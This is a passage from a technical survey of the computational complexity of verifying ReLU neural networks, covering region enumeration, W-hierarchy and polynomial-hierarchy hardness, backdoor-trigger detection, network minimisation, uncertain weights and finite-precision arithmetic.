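Inside one of these regions, the first layer is affine, so each node of the second layer also switches on a line there. Three nodes in the second layer therefore divide each region into at most 7 parts, which gives at most 49 regions for 64 patterns. In general, a network with ℓ layers (ℓ − 1 hidden layers and an affine output layer) and n nodes per hidden layer has at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. For two inputs and ten nodes per hidden layer, the numbers are:

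| Hidden layers | Regions, at most | Activation patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 3,136 | 1,048,576 |
| 3 | 175,616 | 1,073,741,824 |

In 2026, Froese and colleagues wrote out the algorithm that follows from this count:

1. Start with the whole input space as the only region.
2. For each region, compute the affine formulas for the weighted sums of the next hidden layer, and list the cells into which their hyperplanes divide the space.
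3. Intersect each cell with the region, and use a linear program to discard intersections that have no interior.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every hidden layer.
5. On each final region, solve one linear program per output inequality.

The running time is n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in the instance length N, so it is polynomial for fixed d and ℓ. The same list of regions gives the Lipschitz constant.

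Counting regions instead of activation patterns can greatly reduce the number of cases and still leave too many to check. The collision-avoidance networks of Katz and colleagues have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 nodes. Each layer can divide a region into at most about 2.4 million parts, so the whole network has at most about 1.8 · 10^38 regions, compared with 2 · 10^90 activation patterns. For an image classifier, which has many more inputs, counting regions may give no reduction, because n hyperplanes in d dimensions can create all 2^n regions when n is at most d.

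### Two-level lattice networks

In 2021, James Ferlez and Yasser Shoukry used region enumeration to prove that verification takes polynomial time for two architectures when the input dimension is fixed. One has a single hidden layer. The other, the two-level lattice network, computes

f(x) = the maximum over j of the minimum of li(x) over all i in Sj,

where l1, …, lN are affine functions and S1, …, SM are sets of indices. Every continuous piecewise-linear function has this form. A ReLU network that computes the minima and maxima in pairs gets deeper as N grows, but here the extra layers do not multiply the number of regions. The hyperplanes li(x) = lk(x), one for each pair of functions, divide the input space into cells. Within a cell, the order of the N values never changes, so a single li gives the output. There are fewer than N²/2 hyperplanes and therefore at most about N^(2d) cells.

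For lattice networks with one output, an upper bound is much easier to verify than a lower bound. The output exceeds c somewhere exactly when, for some j, all the functions in Sj exceed c at the same input. Checking this takes M linear programs, whatever the input dimension. Finding an input where the output is below c is NP-complete, because an algorithm must choose one function from every Sj so that all the chosen functions are below c at the same input. In the encoding of a 3-SAT formula, each clause becomes a set Sj, with 1/2 − xi for a variable and xi − 1/2 for its negation. If xi > 1/2 counts as true, the minimum for a clause is negative exactly when at least one of its literals is true, so the output is negative exactly when x encodes a satisfying assignment. For (p or q or r) and (not p or not q or r), the output is −1/2 at (1, 0, 0) and 1/2 at (1, 1, 0), where the second clause fails.

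### Injectivity of one hidden layer

A function is injective if no two different inputs give the same output. Applications that need to invert a network, such as some generative models, depend on this property. The hidden layer of the small example network, with nodes ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2), is not injective, because both nodes output 0 throughout the left-hand wedge. Adding the nodes ReLU(−x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1) makes it injective, because the four outputs determine x1 + x2 and x1 − x2.

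Puthawala and colleagues proved in 2022 that a ReLU layer is injective exactly when the weight vectors of the active nodes span the whole input space in every region. A region where they don't is a certificate that the layer is not injective. In 2024, Froese and colleagues proved that deciding injectivity is co-NP-complete, even if each node reads at most two inputs. They also gave an algorithm whose running time is (d + 1)^d times a polynomial, where d is the input dimension, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d.

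The algorithm looks for a region whose active weight vectors do not span the space. It builds up a set of nodes that it assumes to be active, which limits the search to a cone of inputs. At each step, it considers only nodes whose weight vectors are not yet in the span of this set. If some input in the cone makes all of them inactive, the active vectors at that input do not span the space, so the layer is not injective. Otherwise, every input in the cone activates at least one of them. Helly's theorem on intersections of convex sets then implies that some d + 1 of these nodes are enough for every input in the cone to activate at least one. The algorithm tries each of these d + 1 nodes in turn as the next active node. Each choice adds a dimension to the span, so each branch of the search ends after at most d choices.

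For d = 5, the search has at most about 6^5 = 7,776 branches, however many nodes the layer has. Enumerating the regions of a layer with 1,000 nodes could take on the order of 1,000^5 = 10^15 steps.

### The W-hierarchy

Region enumeration is not a fixed-parameter algorithm, because d appears in the exponent of n. The standard evidence that a problem has no such algorithm comes from the W-hierarchy, a series of classes W[1], W[2] and so on. The problems in these classes are to find k objects out of N that together satisfy some condition. Trying every choice takes about N^k steps.

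A problem's level in the hierarchy depends on the circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates needed to check its condition. For W[t], any path through the circuit may contain at most t large gates, meaning gates with more than two inputs. Clique, the problem of finding k vertices that are all joined to each other, is complete for W[1]. Its circuit needs one large AND gate, which combines a small check for each unconnected pair that the two vertices are not both chosen. Dominating set, which asks for k vertices such that every other vertex has a neighbour among them, is complete for W[2]. Its circuit needs a large OR gate for each vertex, over its possible neighbours, and a large AND gate to combine the results.

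A problem is W[1]-hard if every problem in W[1] can be translated into it with a new parameter that depends only on the old one. A fixed-parameter algorithm for any W[1]-hard problem would give one for clique, and most researchers believe clique has none.

### From cliques to positive outputs

Positivity is the problem of deciding whether a network with one output ever gives a positive value. The usual NP-hardness proofs for such problems use one input per Boolean variable, so they don't apply to networks with few inputs. In 2026, Froese and colleagues proved that positivity for networks with ℓ−1 hidden layers is W[ℓ−1]-hard in the input dimension, for every ℓ ≥ 2.

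For one hidden layer and a graph with k colours, the network adds up the T = k + k(k − 1)/2 vertex and edge spikes from their proof for Lipschitz constants. It needs only k inputs, however many vertices the graph has. The sum reaches T if the graph has a clique with one vertex of each colour, and never exceeds T − 1 otherwise. The network subtracts T − 1, so its output is positive for some input exactly when the graph has such a clique. For a triangle with vertices numbered 1, 2 and 4, the network has 18 hidden nodes and outputs 6 − 5 = 1 at (1, 2, 4). If one edge is missing, the output there is 0.

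With more hidden layers, the network can evaluate logical formulas. The k inputs are the indices of the variables to set to true, and spikes in the first hidden layer detect these indices. Each later layer evaluates one level of large gates. For inputs between 0 and 1, an OR is the sum of its inputs capped at 1, and an AND of m inputs is their sum minus m − 1, or 0 if that is negative. This is why the level of the W-hierarchy rises with depth. The one-layer case needs the more delicate clique construction because it has no layer after the spikes to evaluate gates.

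Two related properties inherit the hardness. A network with one output is surjective if it takes every real value. This holds exactly when the network takes both a positive and a negative value after all its biases are set to 0. A bias-free version of the construction always takes a negative value, so it is surjective exactly when it is ever positive. For injectivity, take a network f and add an input t. The new network outputs x unchanged together with

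t − 2·ReLU(t) + 2·ReLU(t − f(x)).

If f(x) is 0 or negative, this expression increases with t. If f(x) = 1, it equals −1 at both t = −1 and t = 1. The new network is therefore injective exactly when f is never positive. It has one more hidden layer than f, so the fixed-parameter algorithm for injectivity is unlikely to extend beyond a single hidden layer.

Positivity can also be stated geometrically. In a one-hidden-layer network without biases, the nodes with positive output weights define one zonotope and the nodes with negative output weights define another. The network is positive somewhere exactly when the first zonotope is not contained in the second. For ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2), the first zonotope is the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and the second is the unit square, which contains the segment, so the output is never positive. Changing the first node to ReLU(x1 + 2x2)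 moves the end of the segment to (1, 2), outside the square, and the output at (0, 1) is 2 − 1 = 1. Zonotope containment, a problem from control theory and robotics, is therefore hard in low dimensions too.

The problem remains hard even when connections are sparse and weights are small. In the one-layer construction, each hidden node has only a constant number of non-zero weights, each at most polynomial in the size of the graph.

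### One input and many layers

Even a network with a single input can have exponentially many regions. The two-node layer

2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

maps 0 to 0, 1/2 to 1, and 1 back to 0. Applying it twice gives two peaks between 0 and 1, and applying it 30 times gives 2^29 peaks from 60 nodes.

Positivity is NP-hard even for networks with one input. To prove this, Froese and colleagues store k choices in a single number as its digits in base n. For n = 10, the number 472 stands for the choices 4, 7 and 2. Each of the first k hidden layers extracts one digit, starting from the left, and the remaining layers evaluate a formula on the digits. Non-integer inputs cannot cause a false positive, because if the formula has no suitable assignment, the last part of the network has no positive output on any real inputs. The parameter is now the number of layers ℓ instead of the input dimension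 d. For d = 1, positivity is W[t]-hard in ℓ for every t. Surjectivity, by contrast, is easy to decide with one input, since it only requires evaluating the bias-free network at 1 and −1, but it is NP-hard with two.

These layers may still be wide, with at least two nodes for every possible non-zero digit. *Iterated Narrow Networks* showed that four nodes per layer are enough for NP-completeness when the network has four inputs. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, October 2026) proved the same for a single input between 0 and 1, where the question is whether the network ever outputs 0.

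The proof encodes a truth assignment as a number x between 0 and 1, written in base 4 with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. Numbers that start with 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and numbers that start with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1. A continuous function can therefore equal 1 on the first interval and 3 on the second, rising from 1 to 3 in the gap between them. Binary would not work because the first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, and a ReLU network, being continuous, cannot compute that jump.

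For example, 7/16 has the base-4 digits 1 and 3, so it encodes "p true, q false". The network reads the digit 1, then computes 4 · 7/16 − 1 = 3/4, which leaves the digit 3. To test a clause, it sets a second number, the flag, to 3/4 and resets the flag to 0 when it reads a digit that makes the clause true. Before starting the next clause, it divides the old flag by 4, so the final value records every failure. For the formula (p or not q) and (not p or q), the input 7/16 fails the second clause and gives 3/4. The input 5/16, which encodes "both true", gives 0.

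But the input can be any number between 0 and 1, and most of them encode nothing. To detect these, Bournez and colleagues use a function F. If the first base-4 digit of x is 1 or 3, then F(x) is 4x minus that digit. Otherwise, F(x) = 1. Since F(1) = 1, a number that reaches 1 stays there. After n applications, the result is 0 exactly at the 2^n valid encodings:

- 7/16 → 3/4 → 0
- 5/16 → 1/4 → 0
- 1/2 → 1 → 1

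The function F jumps at 1/4 and 3/4, so the network replaces each jump with a steep slope of width ε. The slopes create false zeros, but only within ε of a shorter encoding such as 1/4, whose second digit is 0. A filter rebuilds the input digit by digit and writes 1 for missing digits, which turns 1/4 into 5/16. Later layers can magnify a small error exponentially, so ε has to be exponentially small, but writing it down takes only polynomially many digits. The network outputs the number of failed clauses plus the result of F. If the formula is satisfiable, this sum is 0 at a satisfying assignment, and otherwise it is at least 1/2 everywhere.

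Testing the clauses takes three nodes per layer: one for the input, one for the flag and one for intermediate results. The fourth node carries the result of F to the end. The complexity for widths 2 and 3 remains open on the interval from 0 to 1, and Bournez and colleagues conjecture that width 2 is already NP-hard. Width 1 is in P. Each layer of a width-1 network applies a rising, falling or constant function to a single number, so the result never changes direction, and L hidden layers produce at most 2L + 2 pieces.

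### Networks applied repeatedly

A controller runs in a loop, where its output influences its next input. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (November 2026) studies the simplest model of this, a fixed network that receives its own output as the next input. The question is whether some allowed starting point reaches a target set within T applications. For ReLU networks of width 4 with four inputs and four outputs, the complexity depends on how the instance specifies T:

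| Time bound | Complexity |
|---|---|
| T in unary (as T marks) | NP-complete |
| T in binary | NEXP-complete |
| No bound | Undecidable |

If T is written in unary, it is at most the length of the instance, so one can write out the T copies as a single deep network of polynomial size. In binary, T = 2^100 takes only 101 digits, and the written-out network would be exponentially large. NEXP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates of at most exponential length that can be checked in exponential time. It is known to be larger than NP, so the problem with binary T has no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P = NP.

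The proof builds a network that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Two of the four numbers store the machine's tape and state in base-4 digits, and applying the network a constant number of times simulates one step of the machine. A third number holds intermediate results. The fourth becomes positive as soon as the machine reads a digit other than 1 or 3, and it never decreases. The target set requires the fourth number to be 0, which excludes starting points that do not encode a proper tape.

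### Noise on the weights

All these constructions use carefully chosen weights, and small random changes to those weights might remove the hardness. Smoothed analysis studies this possibility by letting an adversary choose an instance, adding slight random noise to its numbers, and averaging the running time over the noise. In 2004, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng used it to explain why the simplex method is fast in practice despite its exponential worst case.

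*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, July 2026) proves that, unless NP is contained in BPP, no exact verifier runs in polynomial expected time on every ReLU network after random noise is added to its weights and biases. BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error, and most complexity theorists consider the containment about as unlikely as P = NP. The noise is Gaussian and independent for each weight and bias. The verifier must always answer correctly for the noisy network, and only its running time is averaged. The result holds for networks with one hidden layer, weights between −1 and 1, and noise with standard deviation 2^−11, or about 0.0005.

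The proof uses a 3-SAT network with four ReLU nodes per clause. If the literals of a clause have the values a, b and c, the clause contributes

(2/3)·(ReLU(a − 1/2) + ReLU(b − 1/2) + ReLU(c − 1/2)) − ReLU((a + b + c)/3 − 1/3).

A clause contributes 1/3 if one, two or three of its literals are true (1/3, 2/3 − 1/3 or 1 − 2/3), and 0 if none are. Rounding each input to 0 or 1 never lowers the total, so the largest output is one third of the largest number of clauses that a single assignment can satisfy.

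If only one clause were violated, noise in a large network could hide the difference of 1/3 in the output. Soltanalian therefore uses a theorem of Johan Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. The largest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second, so a threshold halfway between these values is about 0.017m from each. The noise shifts the output by at most about 0.009m on average, and the probability that it changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8).

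The theorem concerns networks that an adversary chooses before the noise is added, not networks with entirely random weights. It does not imply that trained networks are hard to verify, or that noise never helps a particular verifier.

### What the refuted hypothesis supported

In a September 2026 paper, Froese and colleagues called region enumeration "essentially optimal" under the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI refuted that hypothesis the following month. Only lower bounds on running times depended on it. The hardness results do not need it because they are reductions.

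| Result | Still supported? |
|---|---|
| NP-hardness, including for one input and for width 4 | Yes |
| W[ℓ−1]-hardness of positivity and surjectivity in d | Yes |
| No complete verifier with polynomial expected time under noise, unless NP ⊆ BPP | Yes |
| Positivity, surjectivity, Lipschitz constants and zonotope containment need time N^Ω(d) for fixed ℓ | No |
| Positivity needs time N^Ω(ℓ) for fixed d | No |
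| Injectivity of one layer with m nodes needs time 2^Ω(m+d) | No |

Here N^Ω(d) means the exponent must grow at least in proportion to d, which would rule out a running time such as N^√d. The refutation removes support for these bounds, but it does not prove them false or provide an algorithm that beats them.

The N^Ω(d) bounds came from a chain of two reductions. A sufficiently fast algorithm for positivity would give one for clique, and a clique algorithm with running time N^o(k), where the exponent grows more slowly than k, would solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time. The hypothesis ruled out such a 3-SAT algorithm. The first reduction is still valid, so assuming directly that clique has no N^o(k) algorithm still gives the N^Ω(d) bound for positivity. The bound for injectivity came from separate reductions that do not involve clique.

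The refutation is not known to imply that every problem in W[1] is fixed-parameter tractable. The hypothesis implied that some problem in W[1] is not fixed-parameter tractable, but the converse is not known. The new algorithm does show that one problem in W[1], 3-SAT with k·log N variables, is fixed-parameter tractable in k. Clique has no obvious encoding in this form. Writing down k vertices takes about k·log N bits, but a 3-SAT formula with k·log N variables has fewer than (2k·log N)³ different clauses, which is far too few to record which of the roughly N²/2 pairs of vertices are joined.

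"Essentially optimal" described how the exponent grows, not its exact size. A long-known algorithm for Clique, due to Jaroslav Nešetřil and Svatopluk Poljak, uses fast matrix multiplication to run in about N^(0.79k) steps instead of N^k. Froese and colleagues left open whether positivity allows a similar saving, with a running time of n^(cd) for some c < 1.

The new 3-SAT algorithm has no practical effect on verifiers. Its asymptotic advantage would probably disappear when verification is translated into 3-SAT, because the formula for a network with k ReLU nodes must also describe the arithmetic of a linear program. If the formula has k² variables, the algorithm's bound is larger than 2^k, the number of linear programs needed to try every activation pattern.

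## 2026: alternating quantifiers, uncertain weights and finite precision

Some questions about networks mix "there is" and "for all". For example, is there a patch that makes an image classifier choose one class, whatever the rest of the image shows? Is there a smaller network that gives the same output for every input? If only inputs are unknown, the number of switches between "there is" and "for all" limits how hard such a question can be for piecewise-linear networks. If the weights are unknown too, the constraints contain products of unknowns, and even identity networks can be hard to verify.

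### The polynomial hierarchy

The answer to an NP problem is yes when some certificate passes a polynomial-time test, and the answer to a co-NP problem is yes when every candidate passes. The polynomial hierarchy extends this pattern. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems of the form "is there a p such that, for every q, the pair (p, q) passes the test?", where p and q have polynomial length. Π₂ᵖ contains those of the form "for every p, is there a q such that (p, q) passes the test?". The classes Σₖᵖ and Πₖᵖ have k alternating blocks of quantifiers, so Σ₁ᵖ is NP and Π₁ᵖ is co-NP.

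*Dichotomy Theorems for Alternation-Bounded Quantified Boolean Formulas* uses an equivalent definition, in which Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that an NP algorithm can solve with access to an oracle for NP problems. The hierarchy lies inside PSPACE. If a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem were in NP or co-NP, the hierarchy would collapse to its first level, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

### Sontag's theorem

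In *Real addition and the polynomial hierarchy* (1985), Eduardo Sontag studied sentences about real numbers that use only addition, comparison, "and", "or", "not" and quantifiers. For each fixed k, deciding whether a sentence with k alternating blocks of quantifiers is true is complete for Σₖᵖ if the first block is "there is", and for Πₖᵖ if it is "for all". Sontag classifies these sentences by the k − 1 switches between blocks, while Wurm calls them "k-alternation sentences".

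To apply the theorem, we write the network as a formula. In the small example network, the node h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) becomes

(x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and h1 = x1 + x2) or (x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and h1 = 0).

We describe the whole network by joining one such condition per node with "and", so the formula's length grows linearly with the network's size. A network with 300 ReLU nodes needs 300 conditions. The formula would list the 2^300 activation patterns separately only if we multiplied out all the "or"s.

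The node values are extra variables, but they do not add a block of quantifiers, because the inputs determine them. In a "there is" block, some inputs and node values must satisfy both the network's conditions and the desired property. In a "for all" block, the property must hold for all inputs and node values that satisfy the network's conditions. Reachability therefore has one "there is" block and interval verification has one "for all" block, and the activation-pattern certificates are the case k = 1 of Sontag's theorem.

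The theorem places these problems in the hierarchy even though the quantifiers range over infinitely many real numbers. Ferrante and Rackoff (1975, *A Decision Procedure for the First Order Theory of Real Addition*) had already proved that each quantifier can be restricted to a finite set of rational numbers without changing the truth of the sentence. If the number of quantifier blocks is fixed, numbers of polynomial length are enough. For example, eliminating x from "there is a p such that, for every x, F(p, x)" leaves linear conditions on p. There may be exponentially many conditions, but each comes from only a few of the original inequalities, so its coefficients have polynomially many digits. If a suitable p exists, the corners of the region containing it therefore give one of polynomial length. Cucker and Koiran (1994, *Computing over the reals with addition and order*) describe the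 general relationship as an equivalence between quantifying over the real numbers and over {0, 1}.

A small change to a specification can add a quantifier block. Non-interference requires that a network's output not depend on the secret part of its input. This is a "for all" statement about pairs of inputs with the same public part. Wurm proves that checking it is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. Trained networks will rarely satisfy it exactly. A more realistic requirement is that for every input from one group there is an input from another group with nearly the same output, and vice versa. This puts "there is" after "for all", so the problem is in Π₂ᵖ. Wurm conjectures that it is Π₂ᵖ-complete.

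### Planted triggers

A network has a backdoor if it behaves normally on ordinary inputs but assigns a chosen class to every input that contains a trigger, such as a small patch of fixed pixel values. In Wurm's trigger problem, we are given the network, the coordinates of the patch, a finite set of values for them, an input specification and a target class. We must decide whether some choice of patch values makes the network assign the target class to every allowed input.

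The problem is in Σ₂ᵖ because an algorithm can guess the patch, and the remaining question is then in co-NP. To prove completeness, Wurm starts from a 3-SAT formula whose variables form two groups. Deciding whether some assignment to the first group makes the formula false for every assignment to the second is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The first score is the output of the network M from the robustness proofs, which counts the satisfied clauses. The second score is the constant m − 1/2, where m is the number of clauses. The patch consists of the inputs for the first group, with permitted values 0 and 1, and the target is class 2.

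For the formula (p or q or q) and (p or not q or not q), let p be the patch. The second score is 3/2, and the network behaves as follows:

| Patch value p | Other input q | M | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | any value | 2 | 1 |

Setting p to 0 leaves the contradictory clauses "q" and "not q", so M is at most 1 for every real q. The value 0 is therefore a trigger, and 1 is not.

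A robustness verifier can check one candidate trigger at a time. A 3-by-3 patch of black-or-white pixels has only 512 candidates, but a 4-by-4 patch with 256 grey values per pixel has 2^128. Wurm's theorem implies that, in the worst case, polynomially many queries to a robustness verifier cannot decide the problem unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a backdoor can be planted so that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the network from an honestly trained one.

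### Real-valued triggers

Wurm's hardness proof fails if the patch may contain arbitrary real numbers. In the network M, an input of 1/2 makes both a variable and its negation false. For example, the formula (p or not p or p) is true for both truth values of p. With p as the patch, M is 1 at p = 0 and p = 1, which exceeds the second score of 1/2, so neither value is a trigger. But at p = 1/2, M is 0 and class 2 wins, so the network has a trigger even though no truth value of p makes the formula unsatisfiable.

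Wurm suggests this may help explain why detection methods that search over continuous values sometimes reconstruct "triggers" that nobody planted. The real-valued problem is still in Σ₂ᵖ by Sontag's theorem, but Wurm leaves open whether it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

It is, because the network can penalise patch values other than 0 and 1. For patch values t1, …, tk, let

D = ReLU(1/2 − |t1 − 1/2|) + … + ReLU(1/2 − |tk − 1/2|).

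Each term is the distance from ti to the nearer of 0 and 1 if ti lies between them, and 0 otherwise. The first score changes from M to M + 6m·D. Rounding the patch to truth values changes each literal by at most 2D, each clause by at most 6D and M by at most 6m·D, so the new first score is at least the value of M for the rounded patch. If the formula is still satisfiable after rounding, some input raises this score to at least m, so class 1 wins there and the patch is not a trigger. If a truth assignment makes the formula unsatisfiable, D is 0 and the assignment is still a trigger. So the real-valued trigger problem is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete. In the last example, the first score at p = 1/2 is now 0 + 6·(1/2) = 3, and class 1 wins.

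### Network minimisation

A network is minimal if no network with fewer nodes and the same set of permitted activations computes the same function. To show that a network is not minimal, an algorithm can guess a smaller one and check that the two are equivalent. Equivalence is in co-NP for piecewise-linear activations, so Wurm concluded in 2024 that deciding minimality is in Π₂ᵖ.

This argument assumes that the smaller network's weights have polynomially many digits. The definition of minimality counts only nodes, so it does not limit the length of the weights. Sontag's theorem does not guarantee short weights either, because the weights are unknowns that multiply other unknowns. Wurm acknowledged the assumption in 2026. It remains open whether the assumption can be removed and whether minimality is Π₂ᵖ-complete.

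We can avoid the problem by asking whether removing some non-empty set of hidden nodes leaves the function unchanged. The guess is then a set of nodes, and all remaining weights stay the same. Testing one node at a time is not enough. In ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), deleting either hidden node changes the function, but deleting both does not. A network may not be minimal even if no set of hidden nodes can be deleted. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) needs both of its hidden nodes, but a single identity node computes the same function.

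Minimisation can be hard even when equivalence is easy. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that equivalence is in P for networks with one hidden layer and co-NP-complete for any larger fixed number. But finding the smallest network with one hidden layer can encode subset sum. For the integers 3, 5 and 6 and a target T, consider

f(x) = 3·ReLU(x − 1) + 5·ReLU(x − 2) + 6·ReLU(x − 3) − T·x.

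Four hidden nodes are enough, because a fourth node ReLU(1 − x) can supply the linear term together with ReLU(x − 1). Three are necessary, one for each bend. With exactly three, each node is active either to the left or to the right of its bend. Far to the left, only the left-facing nodes are active, and the slope is minus the sum of their integers. The slope of f there is −T, so three nodes suffice exactly when some of the integers add up to T. For T = 8, the three-node network is

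f(x) = 3·ReLU(1 − x) + 5·ReLU(2 − x) + 6·ReLU(x − 3) − 13.

For T = 7, no selection works and four nodes are needed. Deciding whether a network is minimal among those with one hidden layer is therefore co-NP-hard, even with a single input. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that minimisation is also NP-hard with two hidden layers, and allows the smaller network to have arbitrary real weights.

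### Uncertain weights

A network's weights may differ from their intended values. Attackers or radiation can flip bits in memory, and analog chips reproduce every weight only approximately. In Wurm's weight-fault problem, each weight has a given interval, and the task is to decide whether some weights in these intervals and some allowed input produce an output in a given unsafe set.

If the weights are known, this is reachability, which is in P for identity networks. Unknown weights can multiply each other. Fix the network's only input at 1 and build three identity nodes with uncertain weights a and b:

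u = a·1, v = b·1, w = b·u.

The third node computes ab, so the output condition w = 1 means ab = 1. The weight b appears on two connections, as in a convolutional layer, which uses the same weights at many positions of an image.

Adding the output condition v = 2u gives b = 2a, so 2a² = 1. If both weights lie between 1/2 and 2, the only solution is a = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 and b = √2 ≈ 1.414. Both weights are irrational, so they cannot serve as a certificate.

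The general construction has one weight and one node for each unknown. The output specification contains the conditions of the form x + y = z, and each condition xy = 1 has a product node. For each product, Wurm adds a copy of one weight and an output condition that makes the copy equal to the original, so no weight appears on more than two connections. Deciding whether such conditions have a solution with all unknowns between 1/2 and 2 is the ∃ℝ-complete problem already used for arctangent networks, so the weight-fault problem is ∃ℝ-hard for identity networks. It is also in ∃ℝ, for the same reason as reachability with polynomial activations. The same result holds for ReLU networks, since all values in the construction are positive and ReLU leaves them unchanged.

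Narrower intervals do not help. Near a = b = 1, write a = 1 + δs and b = 1 + δt, where s and t lie between −1 and 1. Then ab = 1 becomes

s + t + δst = 0.

The product st remains with a smaller coefficient, and an exact condition can still detect it. Abrahamsen, Miltzow and Seiferth proved in 2020 that the equation problem stays ∃ℝ-complete when each unknown has its own very short interval. Wurm concludes that for any fixed c, the weight-fault problem remains ∃ℝ-complete even when no weight may deviate by more than P^(−c), where P is the number of weights.

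### When every weight has its own connection

Wurm's construction needs weights that appear on two connections, and the paper leaves open what happens if none do and the intervals are independent. In that case the problem is in NP for all piecewise-linear activations. Suppose that a node receives the values y1, …, yk, and that its weights may deviate from w1, …, wk by at most δ1, …, δk. The weighted sums s that it can produce are exactly those with

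|s − (w1·y1 + … + wk·yk + b)| ≤ δ1·|y1| + … + δk·|yk|.

No other node uses these weights, so they can be chosen independently for each node. The certificate consists of the activation pattern and the signs of the values y. Once both are fixed, all conditions are linear.

In the small example network, the input (0.7, 0.7) has scores 3 and 2.8 and belongs to class 1. If each of the four weights in the first layer may deviate by 0.1, the weighted sum of h1 can range from 1.26 to 1.54. The node h2 can still output 0, so the scores can become 3 and 3.08, which would change the class.

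The problem is also NP-hard for identity networks. Suppose each input xi lies between −1 and 1 and has a connection whose weight also lies between −1 and 1, and the product of the two must be 1. Then xi must be 1 or −1, which can stand for true and false. The input specification encodes the clauses, so that "p or q or not r", for example, becomes p + q − r ≥ −1. If only one weight is uncertain, however, two linear programs are enough, one for each sign of the value it multiplies.

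| Uncertain weights | Identity network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| None | P | NP-complete |
| One, on one connection | P | NP-complete |
| Many, each on one connection | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Many, some on two connections | ∃ℝ-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |

The corresponding safety question is whether every permitted choice of weights and inputs gives a safe output. Wurm proves that it is complete for ∀ℝ, the class of complements of ∃ℝ problems, when the network uses ReLU, and leaves the identity case open. It is ∀ℝ-complete there too if weights may appear on any number of connections. An identity network multiplies the weights along each path, so it can compute

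(ab − 1)² = a²b² − 2ab + 1

and add up such squares for all the equations. The output is 0 if every equation holds and positive otherwise. Asking whether it is always positive therefore amounts to asking whether the equations have no solution.

These results limit verifiers based on mixed-integer linear programming, because no polynomial-size encoding of this kind covers shared uncertain weights unless ∃ℝ equals NP. *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (Meiburg, 2026) places ∃ℝ in the counting hierarchy, which starts from problems of deciding whether more than half of all possible certificates pass a test. The previous general upper bound was PSPACE, which contains this hierarchy. Meiburg's proof, written almost entirely by ChatGPT, places ∃ℝ in the fourth level, while a similar proof that OpenAI released in October 2026 places it in the 26th.

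Repairing a network means changing at most k weights so that the network satisfies its specification on every input. This combines uncertain weights with alternating quantifiers. Wurm shows that the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ if the new weights must come from a finite grid. If they may be any real numbers in a given range, the problem is in ∃∀ℝ, one level above ∃ℝ in the real hierarchy. *Beyond the Existential Theory of the Reals* (2022) describes this hierarchy.

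### Finite precision

Computers evaluate networks with fixed-point or floating-point numbers instead of exact real numbers. A fixed-point format stores multiples of a fixed power of 1/2, while a floating-point format stores a number's leading digits and an exponent. Both round the results of calculations, so a proof about the exact network may not hold for the program that runs. For example, x1/3 + x2/3 + x3/3 equals 1 at (1, 1, 1), but if the weights are rounded to the nearest quarter, the result is 3/4.

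Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, prove that reachability remains NP-complete for what they call quantised networks, whose weights are already stored in a finite format. Membership in NP is simpler to prove than for real inputs because the input has a limited number of digits and can itself serve as the certificate. An algorithm checks it by running the network on it with the same rounding. The 3-SAT construction still works because it needs only simple constants such as 0, 1/2 and 1, and about log n binary digits for the integer parts of its sums.

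This argument also covers bit-level specifications, which can include conditions such as "the last bit is 0" that linear inequalities cannot express. An algorithm can check such a condition quickly once it knows the input and output, so bit-level specifications alone do not take the problem out of NP.

The complexity can rise if the instance contains a network with rational weights and, separately, the number of bits used to evaluate it. If this number is written in binary, it can be exponentially larger than the size of the instance, as can the time bound for a network applied repeatedly. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved in 2021 that verification with bit-level specifications is PSPACE-hard in this setting. Later work often cites their result as if it applied to quantised networks in general.

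Alsmann and colleagues prove a matching upper bound for some formats, using an automaton that reads the inputs and outputs one bit at a time, starting with the last. To check y = 3x, for example, it only needs to store the carry, which never exceeds 2 however long the numbers are. If x is 101 in binary (5), it accepts only y = 1111 (15). For a whole network, the automaton also stores the activation pattern, its position and information about rounding. It has exponentially many states, but each has a short description, so a PSPACE algorithm can decide whether the automaton accepts at least one input.

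Floating-point addition must first align numbers with different exponents. If the exponents can differ by an exponential amount, the automaton must store exponentially many bits. The PSPACE bound therefore covers fixed-point arithmetic and floating-point arithmetic with a constant exponent width. For general floating-point arithmetic, Alsmann and colleagues prove only that the problem is in NEXP.

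| Arithmetic | Linear specifications | Bit-level specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Network already stored in a finite format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed-point, width given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating-point with constant exponent width, precision given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| General floating-point, widths given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |

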